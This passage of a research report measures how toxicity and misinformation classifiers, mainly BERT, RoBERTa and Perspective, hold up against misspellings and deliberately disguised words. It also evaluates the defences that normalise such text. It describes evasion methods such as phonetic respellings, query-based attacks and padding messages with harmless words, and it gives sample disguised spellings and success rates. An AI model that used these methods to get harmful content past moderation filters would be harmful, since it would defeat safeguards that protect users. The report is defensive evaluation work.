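A typo can fall on any word, but someone avoiding a filter alters the word that the filter would catch. The new spelling has to stay readable, which limits how much the writer can change. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe a trade-off in which changing a message more makes its meaning harder for both readers and moderation programs to recognise.

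To measure the trade-off between hiding a statement's meaning from a classifier and keeping it readable, a researcher altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and at five strengths, which gave 700 versions. With about half the words misspelled, GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements as misinformation. Code words hid the meaning much better, and an average of 2.7 per statement made the model miss half of the statements. But the model could work out what a single code word stood for only 40% of the time. Respelling therefore seems to be a weak disguise that is easy to read. However, the test used language models in place of human readers, and people who already know a code word would do better.

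Someone trying to get past a filter usually learns only whether each message got through, which is far less information than TextFooler gets from a query. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, observed such attempts on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, where the filter replaces blocked text with hash signs. They recorded about two million chat messages and read 12,612 of them, from 94 users whom the filter had caught repeatedly. Many of these users tried again with another spelling, a code word or a message split over several lines. They were searching for a version that would get through, as an automated attack does, but by hand.

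The study does not show how common respelling is. The messages came from screen recordings. The program that converted them to text often misread hash signs as "H" or "4", so some apparent digit substitutions may be text that the filter had already masked. Kaushik and her co-authors also removed messages more than 85% similar to another, which could delete a second attempt that differed by one letter.

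### Collecting respellings by sound

The 600,000 respellings mentioned at the start of this report come from a program called ANTHRO. Le and colleagues ran it on 18.3 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries, which they chose because offensive writing is likely to contain respelled words. It relies on the fact that "republikan" still sounds like "republican":

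1. It gives each word a code for its sound. The starting point is Soundex, an indexing system for surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530.
2. It treats a look-alike character such as "0" as the letter it resembles. In the main experiments it also keeps the first two letters instead of one, which separates more words that merely share a few consonants.
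3. It groups all words with the same code. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both have the code DE5263.
4. To find variants of a word, it takes the word's group and keeps the members within a chosen Levenshtein distance.

The main experiments used a distance limit of 1, which excludes some obvious disguises. For example, "Dirrrty" has two extra letters, so it would not count as a variant of "dirty". The limit does allow "demokRATs", because the program ignores capitals when it counts edits.

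ANTHRO also can't distinguish deliberate misspellings from accidental ones. People wrote all 600,000 variants in its collection, but some are typos rather than disguises. Ye and colleagues point out that it would treat "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other.

Le and colleagues used the collection to check whether people write the spellings that attack programs produce. They generated variants of offensive words with ANTHRO and three attacks: TextBugger, DeepWordBug and VIPER, which replaces letters with accented ones. For Reddit, they checked variants of five common swear words and counted each one that at least 50 people had used. For news sites, they searched 34 million comments for variants of more than 3,000 words.

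| Program | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO leads partly because it collects its variants from Reddit and news comments. The low figures for the attacks are more informative. About 93% of TextBugger's variants never occurred in 34 million comments, so a defence tested on TextBugger is tested mostly on spellings that hardly anyone uses.

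### How people judged the variants

Le and his co-authors then turned ANTHRO into an attack. It ranks the words of a comment by their influence on the classifier, as TextBugger does, and replaces each with the human-written variant that most lowers the classifier's confidence. They ran this attack and TextBugger on 200 toxic comments and kept the comments on which both fooled BERT.

Crowd workers and professional annotators saw the original comment with the two altered versions. They chose the one that better preserved the meaning and, in a separate task, the one that a person was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that everyone preferred ANTHRO, the averages were:

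| Question | Crowd workers | Professional annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Which preserves the meaning better? | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Which is more likely to be human? | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 50% and 40% over TextBugger. These seem to be the averages measured against 0.5, so they don't mean that people understood 50% more comments. Each average comes from about 50 comparisons, which is enough to show a preference but not to measure its size precisely.

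The judges found "faiilure" easier to understand than TextBugger's "faioure", and they had seen spellings like "ign0rant" online but not "ignorajt". They also said some of ANTHRO's variants looked like real typos.

### Training BERT on human variants

For a defence, Le and colleagues collected variants from a separate set of news comments, used them to attack a BERT classifier, and added the altered texts to its training data. This is adversarial training with human spellings. They also built a classifier that receives only the sound codes, so it cannot distinguish "republikan" from "republican". These are the attack success rates on two of their three tasks, first with ANTHRO's variants alone and then with TextBugger's edits as well:

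| Defence | Toxic comments, ANTHRO | Toxic comments, both | Cyberbullying, ANTHRO | Cyberbullying, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 82% | 71% | 88% |
| Training on human variants | 41% | 72% | 35% | 67% |
| Sound codes only | 14% | 86% | 15% | 92% |

Training on human-written variants roughly halves the success of an attack that uses them. It helps much less when the attack can also make TextBugger's letter edits, which matches the pattern of transfer in the previous section. The sound-based classifier does best against respellings that keep the sound but fails against edits that change it.

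The NeuSpell spelling corrector seemed to help less with human variants than with artificial ones. Added after two simpler clean-up steps, it lowered the success rate of TextBugger by 14.7 points on average and that of ANTHRO by only 7.5. Capitals probably account for most of this gap, because only ANTHRO changes them. On BERT, which ignored capitals in this experiment, the corrector lowered both success rates by about 12 points. On RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals, it lowered TextBugger's by 18 points and ANTHRO's by 3. Le and his co-authors instead attribute the gap to human spellings being more varied than the rules behind such correctors.

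Le's group also tested Perspective, a service run by Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. Publishers such as the *New York Times* have used it. On 200 toxic comments, its "precision" fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a program replaced a quarter of the words with randomly chosen human variants, and to 0.82 when it replaced half. Because all the comments were toxic, precision in the usual sense would always be 1, so the figure is presumably the share that Perspective detected. It fell to 0.12 when an attack algorithm selected which words to change and how to spell them, using TextBugger's edits as well as the human variants.

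As with typos and synonyms, most of the difference between 0.82 and 0.12 comes from the search. A commenter who makes a few attempts would get a result somewhere between the two, but these figures aren't enough to tell where.

BERT trained on human variants performed better under random replacement and outperformed Perspective by 3% to 14%. This result, too, covers only toxic comments, so a classifier that had become more likely to flag any comment would show the same improvement.

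### NoisyHate: one disguised word per comment

Ye and colleagues, a group that includes two of ANTHRO's developers, built a fixed test set so that others could compare classifiers on human spellings. They started from about two million public comments that came with toxicity ratings, and prepared them as follows:

1. They removed duplicates, links, numbers and emojis, and discarded every text that contained a non-standard English word. About 132,000 texts remained.
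2. They trained BERT to detect toxicity, deleted each word of a text in turn and measured how far BERT's confidence moved. They altered only the word with the largest effect.
3. They replaced this word with a variant from ANTHRO. Repeated letters would have dominated, so they gave rarer kinds of respelling a higher chance.

This produced 2,120 sentences. Five crowd workers then compared each one with its original and were asked to click on the altered word and rate how well it could replace the standard spelling. Ye and her co-authors dropped the sentences in which workers had not found the altered word, leaving 1,707, and then those with poor ratings, leaving 1,339.

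Workers had instructions to reject "coll" for "cool" as something a person was unlikely to write. "Coll" looks like an ordinary typo, and rejecting such spellings left a set that mostly contains respellings that seem deliberate. Workers accepted 88.8% of the sentences in which capitals spell out another word, as in "democRATs". They rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters, which are harder to decipher.

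Ye and her co-authors ran four spell-checkers on the set. These are the shares of altered words that each one restored:

| Spell-checker | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Symbols or digits | Capitals | Capitals that spell a word | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search suggestions | 69.8% | 75.1% | 32.2% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 75.5% |
| pyspellchecker | 54.4% | 48.0% | 80.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 72.8% |
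| Bing | 40.6% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 94.3% | 96.3% | 63.3% |
| NeuSpell | 29.4% | 55.0% | 44.8% | 86.7% | 93.1% | 58.3% |

The overall figures, from 58% to 76%, overstate how well the checkers correct disguised words. Ye and her co-authors converted the output to lowercase before comparing it with the original, so "sTuPId" counts as corrected even if a checker leaves it unchanged. For the three kinds of respelling that change the letters themselves, the simple averages range from 43% for NeuSpell to 61% for pyspellchecker.

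Pyspellchecker is a basic program that offers the most likely word within a small edit distance. Ye and her co-authors think it did well because it always guesses, while the other tools leave a word unchanged when their confidence is low. Always guessing helps on a test where every sentence contains a disguised word. In ordinary comments, it would probably also "correct" names and slang, which the test does not measure.

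Restoring the spelling can also remove part of the meaning. A normaliser that turns "democRATs" into "democrats" deletes the insult, so the classifier receives a neutral word.

### The fall in detection

Ye's group then tested three classifiers, counting a comment as detected if its toxicity score was above 0.5:

| Classifier | Standard spelling | One word disguised |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets | 91.5% | at most 55.7% |
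| BERT | between 81.4% and 91.5% | 55.7% |
| Perspective | 81.4% | 67.2% |

Perspective missed the most toxic comments in standard spelling but the fewest when a word was disguised. It still lost 14 points, or about one in six of the toxic comments it had detected. RoBERTa had the highest accuracy on clean text but lost at least 36 points when words were disguised. As with typos, a developer who relied on clean-text scores would have chosen the wrong classifier for disguised comments.

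Perspective had become much better at resisting older attacks by then. Between 2017 and 2019, several papers had printed examples of small changes that greatly lowered its score. Ye and her co-authors submitted four of these examples again in 2022:

| Altered word | Original score | Score after the change, as first published | Score after the change, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
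| "mo.ron" | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| a politician's name, with foreign letters | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| a swear word, one letter changed | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

All four are now above 0.5, though the last only just. The third is a weak test of disguised insults, because the comment also contains "stupid" in its normal spelling. Ye and her co-authors attribute the rise to defences that Jigsaw added over the years. It is unclear whether Jigsaw trained on these examples or improved the model in general.

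At the same threshold, Perspective missed nearly a third of the NoisyHate comments, so a test on these four sentences alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved. Four sentences are a very small sample, and they are also the ones the developers were most likely to have seen.

### What NoisyHate leaves out

Every comment in NoisyHate is toxic, so the test cannot measure false alarms. Tests of detectors for machine-written text have the same gap. Lowering the threshold would raise every figure, but the classifier would also wrongly flag an unknown number of additional harmless comments.

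Using BERT to choose which word to alter makes the test harder than random noise would. For Perspective, this is probably realistic, since the word that matters most to a toxicity classifier is often the one a commenter would disguise. For BERT itself, it may exaggerate the drop in performance, because the altered word is one that a similar model relied on. The test is still milder than an attack, which would also try several spellings and keep the one that harms the classifier most.

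The respellings were injected into unusually tidy text, because Ye's group had discarded everything with a non-standard word. A real comment with one disguised word may well also contain slang, typos and a second disguised word. The mix of respellings is artificial too, because the group made the rare kinds more common. The overall figure of 67.2% is therefore not an estimate of what share of disguised comments Perspective would detect on a real site.

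Researchers will be unable to repeat the test on Perspective after 31 December 2026, when the service closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss what the closure means for research that used the service for measurement. The scores from 2022 describe a version that Jigsaw may since have changed, so they are best read as a historical result.

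### Normalisers with hand-written rules

Some disguises are easy to reverse by rule. If a writer replaces a Latin letter with a Greek one that looks the same, a program with a table of such pairs can change it back before the text reaches the classifier. Unlike the word recogniser described earlier, this program needs no training and doesn't have to predict the intended word.

Meta built a normaliser of this kind, which Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, put in front of five hate-speech classifiers. It removes invisible characters and surplus punctuation, converts look-alike letters, and restores a list of censored words. It processed about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server processor. The classifiers had already trained on texts that people had written to fool earlier versions. Averaged over the five, the scores were:

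| Alteration | Without the normaliser | With the normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard symbols in place of letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Simulated typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Texts by security specialists | 39.5 | 41.3 |

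A program made the alterations in all the middle rows. Where the normaliser has an exact rule, it recovers nearly all of the loss, and it does no harm to unaltered text. The last row comes from 98 hateful texts that members of a cybersecurity team wrote and disguised themselves. They worked from their own knowledge in the first half of the session, and in the second half they could read the normaliser's code and try to get around it.

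The normaliser gained only 1.8 points on these texts. Bitton and her co-authors explain that the team often used keyboard symbols and misspellings, which the program does not handle. They write in their introduction that the program provides sufficient gains even against people who adapt to it, but 1.8 points on 98 texts is weak support for that. The paper gives no scores for undisguised versions of the texts, so it is unclear how much of the low score is due to the disguises and how much to unusually difficult content.

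A more recent example comes from the Polish company Billennium. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a classifier that checks Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their normaliser converts look-alike letters, rejoins words that someone has spaced out, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. They tested it on 520 Polish prompts, nearly all of them requests for help with something illegal, after altering the prompts by program in six ways. The table gives the share of the classifier's decisions that differ from its decisions on the unaltered prompts:

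| Alteration | Flipped labels, no normaliser | Flipped labels, with normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing Polish accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The normaliser raised the average F1 over the five categories from 0.405 to 0.473. The average on unaltered prompts was 0.496, so the normaliser recovered about three quarters of the loss. The shares in the table are percentages of labels, not prompts. Each prompt gets five yes-or-no labels, so flipping 8.7% of labels could affect anywhere from 9% of prompts, if all five labels flip on each affected prompt, to 44%, if only one does.

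Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop" because the normaliser reverses changes they had made themselves. They had also trained the classifier on three of the six alterations. The perfect result for look-alike letters shows that the table of letter pairs works in both directions, much as Pruthi's recogniser was unaffected by swapped inner letters by design. When the program combined several alterations, more than half of the flips remained. Górski and colleagues make no claim about people who adapt to the normaliser, and they report no test on spellings disguised by real users.

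The result for repeated letters is still encouraging for human text, because people often stretch words. Spell-checkers tend to miss stretched words because each extra letter increases the distance from the dictionary spelling. A rule that shortens runs of repeated letters works however long the run is.

Baszta's tests also show that an all-harmful test set can mislead. Of the 520 prompts, 97% are crime-related, so a classifier that only ever answered "crime" would reach an F1 of 0.910 when all categories are pooled. Górski and his co-authors found that thresholds chosen on these prompts made Baszta flag every safe text as crime. They then chose thresholds on a more balanced collection, which they also used in the test of the normaliser. Even so, the classifier wrongly flagged 57.8% of the harmless texts in a Polish set of hate-speech tests and 85.5% of those in a collection of posts labelled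 by moderators' decisions, and a normaliser that keeps such a classifier's decisions stable also preserves its false alarms.

### Disguised words in messages from 2026

A limited search found no 2026 study that measures how often moderation models detect disguised spellings collected from users, though one may exist. The closest figures come from the Roblox study. Kaushik and Hasan needed a way to find harmful conversations among two million messages, so they labelled 2,000 blocks of about 50 messages by hand and tested four language models on them. The best, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the harmful conversations, but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were harmful.

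Of the tests in this section, only these messages and Meta's 98 texts contain disguised words exactly where users put them. But the two percentages cover every kind of harmful conversation, including ones in which each word is spelled normally and the harm only becomes clear over several turns. The recordings also show the chat after Roblox's filter had masked what it caught, so the model was working on cases the filter had missed, and its recall on all disguised words could be higher.

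Kaushik and her co-authors recommend catching respelled words with rules and regularly updated word lists, which would be faster and cheaper than a language model, and keeping the language model for conversations that need context. Meta's results support the idea for disguises already listed, but the Roblox users kept inventing new ones after each block. The Roblox study did not test the combination.

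## From a benchmark score to accuracy in use: a worked calculation

Most of the experiments so far scored clean, mistyped and disguised text separately. A classifier in use receives them mixed together, so its accuracy depends on how much of each kind arrives. Let $s_k$ be the share of traffic that belongs to kind $k$, and $a_k$ the classifier's accuracy on that kind. If each text belongs to exactly one kind, accuracy in use is

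$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{use}} = \sum_k s_k\,a_k$$

An attack benchmark doesn't measure any of the shares, and it gives at best a rough estimate of one of these accuracies, because accuracy under attack can be higher or lower than accuracy on the text people write.

### A defence that lowers accuracy but catches more abuse

All the figures in this example are invented. A website uses a classifier to detect toxic messages, and its developers are considering a defence against disguised spelling:

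| Kind of text | Share of traffic | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| Mistyped | 14% | 90% | 88% |
| Disguised | 1% | 20% | 70% |

The defence raises accuracy by 50 points on disguised text and lowers it by 2 points on everything else. Without it, accuracy in use is $0.85 \times 95 + 0.14 \times 90 + 0.01 \times 20 = 93.55\%$. With it, accuracy is $0.85 \times 93 + 0.14 \times 88 + 0.01 \times 70 = 92.07\%$. Accuracy falls by about 1.5 points because disguised text is only 1% of the input, so the gain there adds just 0.5 points overall, while the loss on the other 99% subtracts about 2.

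If a defence loses $c$ points on ordinary text and gains $g$ points on disguised text, it raises accuracy in use only when the disguised share is above $c/(c+g)$. In this example the threshold is $2/52$, or 3.8%. The results reported earlier give thresholds for two real defences against misspellings. Pruthi's corrector with the neutral fallback lost 2.0 points on clean film reviews and gained 29.2 under a one-edit attack, so it raises accuracy only when more than 6.4% of reviews contain such an edit. Balanced RobEn lost 10.1 points and gained 66.8, for a threshold of 13%. Both thresholds apply when an attack has chosen every misspelling. Accidental typos do less harm, so there is less accuracy to recover and the threshold is higher.

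The developers may care more about how many toxic messages they catch than about overall accuracy. Suppose that 70% of toxic messages are undisguised and 30% are disguised, and that the accuracies in the table also hold for toxic messages alone. The undefended classifier then detects $0.7 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 20 = 72.5\%$ of them, and the defended one detects $0.7 \times 93 + 0.3 \times 70 = 86.1\%$. The defence therefore raises detection by 13.6 points, even though it lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

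### Misses and false alarms

Both results can hold on the same website. Take 300,000 messages and suppose that only toxic ones contain disguised words. There are then 3,000 disguised messages, which make up 30% of 10,000 toxic messages. The errors are:

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages missed | 2,750 | 1,390 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 16,600 | 22,400 |
| All errors | 19,350 | 23,790 |

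The defence prevents 1,360 misses and causes 5,800 more false alarms, or about 4.3 for each miss it prevents. It is worth using if a miss does more than 4.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true if a flag only sends the message to a human moderator, who needs a few seconds to release it. If a flag suspends the writer's account, the extra false alarms are much harder to justify.

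As a simpler alternative, the developers could leave the classifier undefended and lower the toxicity score at which it flags a message. This would also catch more abuse and cause more false alarms. A fair test would set both versions to produce the same number of false alarms and then compare how much abuse each one misses. NoisyHate can't be used for this comparison because it contains no harmless messages.

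### When writers respond to the filter

The calculation assumes a fixed 3,000 disguised messages, but writers react to being blocked. Suppose every writer keeps trying new spellings until one gets through, and each attempt has the same chance of detection. The undefended classifier stops 20% of attempts, so the 3,000 attempts represent 2,400 different messages, all of which eventually appear. The defended classifier stops 70%, so the same 2,400 messages now take 8,000 attempts. The defence raises detection on disguised text from 20% to 70%, and the disguised share of traffic rises from 1% to 2.6%, but all 2,400 messages still appear on the site.

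Few people are that persistent. If everyone gave up after three attempts, the classifier would stop 34% of these writers with the defence and less than 1% without it. That is a real benefit, but about half of what one would expect from the 70% detection rate.

The accuracies can change too. The Roblox users described earlier turned to code words and split messages when a spelling failed, and a defence against respelling may not recognise either. Suppose that after some months half of all toxic messages are disguised and the defended classifier detects only 40% of those. It then detects $0.5 \times 93 + 0.5 \times 40 = 66.5\%$ of toxic messages, less than the 72.5% that the undefended classifier detected before the change. If the undefended classifier still detects 20% of disguised messages, it would now detect only 57.5% of toxic messages, so the defence would still be helping, even though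 comparing the two periods would suggest that it had lowered detection. To check this, the developers would have to run both versions on the same recent messages.

### How many texts a comparison needs

A measured accuracy also has a sampling error. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independently chosen texts, the usual 95% margin is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 400 noisy texts and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 3.9 points either way. A 2-point difference between two defences amounts to eight texts, which could easily be chance. If each defence were tested on its own 400 texts, the margin on the difference would be 5.5 points.

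Testing both defences on the same texts reduces the number of texts needed, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of the texts, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is 3.1 points with 400 texts and 2 points with about 960. With separate samples, a 2-point margin requires about 3,100 texts for each defence.

Accuracy needs to be measured most precisely on the kinds of text that make up most of the traffic. In the example, an error of one point in clean accuracy shifts the estimate of accuracy in use by 0.85 points, while an error of ten points on disguised text shifts it by only 0.1 points. Papers that test defences often make the mistake of measuring accuracy under attack carefully while dismissing a loss of a point or two on clean text as negligible.

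Detection among toxic messages depends heavily on accuracy on disguised text, which is hard to collect. If 1% of traffic is disguised, a random sample of 400 messages contains about four examples, and finding 400 examples means labelling about 40,000 messages. It takes less labelling to collect disguised messages separately, for instance from user reports, and weight the accuracy on them by their share, estimated from a random sample. But users report only messages they notice and object to, so the reported messages may not be typical.

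### How common typos and disguised words are

Some of the clearest figures on typos come from search engines. Google reports that one in ten queries is misspelled, and Microsoft's *Speller100* gives about 15% for Bing. Google has also recorded more than 10,000 variants of queries like "YouTube", and many misspelled queries appear only once.

Both percentages are shares of queries, and longer texts are more likely to contain an error. If a query has three words on average and errors are independent, errors in 10% of queries correspond to errors in 3.5% of words, and 15% corresponds to 5.3%. These word rates are close to the 4.7% of tokens found earlier in essays by native English students. At rates of 3.5% to 5.3%, between half and two thirds of 20-word comments would contain an error. The invented share of 14% is therefore plausible for search queries but probably too low for comments. Raising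 it would not change the comparison above, because the example's defence loses two points on both clean and mistyped text, but it could reverse the result for a defence that helps with typos.

A limited search found no measurement of what share of words in live traffic are disguised. An estimate from a filter's own records would be too low because they leave out the disguises that worked. Counting every unusual spelling would overestimate the share, since people also respell words for emphasis, to express a group identity or to represent a dialect, as Sperduti and Moreo point out.

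A website can still estimate the share of messages that contain a disguised word by having people read a random sample, and a rough estimate may be enough. If 20 of 2,000 messages contain one, the estimate is 1%, and the true share is plausibly between about 0.6% and 1.4%. That whole range is far below the 3.8% at which the example's defence would start to raise overall accuracy.

### Judging an attack by the attacker's aims

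Without examples from users, developers need an attack that resembles what evaders do. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that most published attacks do not resemble it. Researchers usually test them on film reviews or sentence inference, where nobody has much reason to evade a classifier. They also let the attack read the classifier's confidence and require changes that a reader would hardly notice, and neither condition fits someone sending abuse.

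Chen and his co-authors propose judging security attacks mainly by whether they fool the detector, keep the harmful meaning and make few queries. Whether the changes are small and the text is fluent matters less. They also collected ten datasets for tasks where people have a motive to evade detection, such as detecting spam, fake reviews and toxic comments.

Their own attack, ROCKET, imitates simple tricks and sees only the verdict. It adds words typical of acceptable text to the start or end of the message. It then picks words at random and inserts a space or a character, or deletes, swaps or replaces letters, until the message passes or the attack reaches its limit. These are results for BERT on a set of tweets labelled as hateful or not. Three people per text rated how well the altered versions kept their toxic meaning, and those ratings also cover a second set of comments:

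| Attack | Success rate | Queries per tweet | Meaning kept, from 0 to 2 | Restored by a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 | 85.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 | 17.0% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 | 0.9% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 | 12.8% |

The defence in the last column uses word frequencies to find substituted words. It restored 85% of the tweets that TextFooler had attacked successfully, but only about one in eight of ROCKET's and almost none of DeepWordBug's.

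Attack success rates also differ greatly between tasks. On two collections of spam e-mails, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time. The success rate of an attack on toxic tweets is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate against a spam filter, even one built on the same model.

ROCKET is less realistic than its simple rules suggest. For toxic text, its settings add the word "peace" 180 times to the end of the message. The tweets average 14 words, so more than 90% of a typical altered tweet is "peace". BERT may be reacting mostly to this padding, and Chen and colleagues don't report results for the padding or the misspellings alone. A filter for long repetitions would block these messages without improving how the classifier handles disguised words. If the insult is still readable at the start, the high score for preserved meaning is unsurprising. Chen and colleagues drew their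 rules from real cases, experienced practitioners and earlier papers, but also from their own intuition, and they don't measure how often users apply each rule.

### Objections to visible attacks

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) takes the opposite position, arguing that people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words, so a practical attack has to be hard to notice and grammatically correct. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still treats imperceptibility as necessary.

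Visible tampering can spoil a phishing e-mail but not an insult. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they look natural. Visible changes can also fail if a moderator reviews the message. Chen's ranking of aims seems more sensible for abusive messages that no moderator reads.

Another objection is that many attackers may use whatever is most convenient, including public implementations of published attacks, as *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022) assumes. If so, TextFooler is a realistic threat even though few people would think of its substitutions themselves. But a public implementation doesn't give an attacker access to the classifier's confidence scores. In Chen's test, where the attacks could use only the classifier's verdict, TextFooler succeeded on about one tweet in ten. The test covered only BERT, and an attacker might do better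 by practising on a copy of the classifier.

The thesis *A mixed-method approach to analyze the robustness of natural language processing classifiers* presents a framework in which researchers set limits on an attack to suit a particular threat, rather than follow a fixed ranking of aims. They measure how often the attack succeeds and how much computation it uses, and ask people how manipulated the text seems. Tighter limits improve the text but lower the success rate. Developers would still have to decide which limits match their own users.

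### BODEGA: query counts and targeted attacks

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, a benchmark for classifiers that detect misinformation. Its four tasks are to recognise articles from highly partisan sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and social-media threads that start with a rumour.

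BODEGA separates untargeted attacks, which succeed if they change the label in any direction, from targeted attacks. A targeted attack succeeds only if it makes the classifier label as credible misinformation that it had previously caught, which is what someone spreading a rumour wants.

For each text, the BODEGA score is zero if the label stays the same. Otherwise it is the product of two similarities between the original and altered text, one for meaning and one for characters:

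$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[f(x^*) \ne f(x)] \times \mathrm{Sem}(x,x^*) \times \mathrm{Char}(x,x^*)$$

A high average score means that the attack often succeeds with small changes. These are the scores of the best attack on BERT for each task, which may be a different attack in the two settings:

| Task | Untargeted score | Queries | Targeted score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.60 | 648 | 0.57 | 754 |
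| Propaganda | 0.50 | 962 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 147 | 0.41 | 207 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 4,425 | 0.39 | 174 |

Rumour detection looks like the most robust task when every changed label counts as a success for the attacker. But for someone trying to pass off a rumour as credible, the score is almost twice as high and the best attack needs 174 queries instead of 4,425. This is probably because only about a third of the threads are rumours, so the classifier may lean towards calling a thread credible.

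BODEGA counts queries but doesn't limit them. Przybyła and colleagues explain that services allow very different numbers of attempts, and that an attacker who knows the training data could build a copy of the classifier and query it freely. Developers can apply their own limit to the counts. At ten submissions a day, 174 queries would take two and a half weeks and 4,425 would take more than a year. These times are only a rough guide, because an attack designed for few attempts would search differently. The attacks also use the classifier's confidence scores, which Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge platforms don't currently reveal.

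They also list as a weakness the use of an automatic similarity score to decide whether an altered text should keep its old label. They checked the 20 highest-scoring texts in each task, all from BERT-Attack against a small network, and judged that 66 of the 80 had kept their meaning. For rumours, only 12 of 20 had. In one fact-checking example, the attack changed "1986 film" to "1987 film", which made a true claim false. Texts with lower scores would probably have kept their meaning less often.

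BODEGA and Chen's proposal also differ on what makes an attack dangerous. Adding "peace" 180 times would lower a typical tweet's character similarity to the original below 0.1, so ROCKET's tweets would score close to zero on BODEGA even if they all fooled the classifier and stayed readable.

The accuracy-in-use calculation uses the share of caught misinformation that passes after alteration, which BODEGA reports separately from similarity. This share is imprecise because each task has only 400 to 416 texts for attacks, and a targeted attack uses only some of them. If a third of the 415 threads for the rumour task are rumours, at most about 140 can be attacked. If half of the attacks succeed, the margin of error is more than 8 percentage points either way.

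### Tests for a claim about use

Suppose the developers in the example want to claim that their defence improves detection on their website at an acceptable cost. To support this, they would need four kinds of test, each with and without the defence:

- Clean text from the website, including plenty of harmless messages, to measure false alarms. This needs the largest sample, because most traffic is clean and a difference of one point matters.
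- Held-out noise, such as typos from a source that played no part in designing or training the defence. Google's many one-off misspellings are a reason to keep the individual misspellings separate too, as well as the program or collection they come from.
- Observed user text, with errors and disguises exactly where people put them. A random sample also provides the shares for the formula. The developers should store the messages before any filter masks or removes them, or the most easily detected disguises will be missing.
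- An attack adapted to the defence, to estimate what happens once writers respond. The testers should know how the defence works but get only the verdicts and number of attempts that a user would get.

The adapted attack needs a second version with full access to the classifier's scores, in case the defence has only made adversarial examples harder to find. This version should include the temperature correction by Raina and colleagues.

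The observed text and the shares go out of date as writers adapt, so the developers would have to repeat those tests after release. They could run the undefended version in the background on a random sample of new messages and have people label only the messages that the two versions classify differently. This takes far less labelling than the whole sample would, and it is enough to count the misses the defence prevents and the false alarms it adds.
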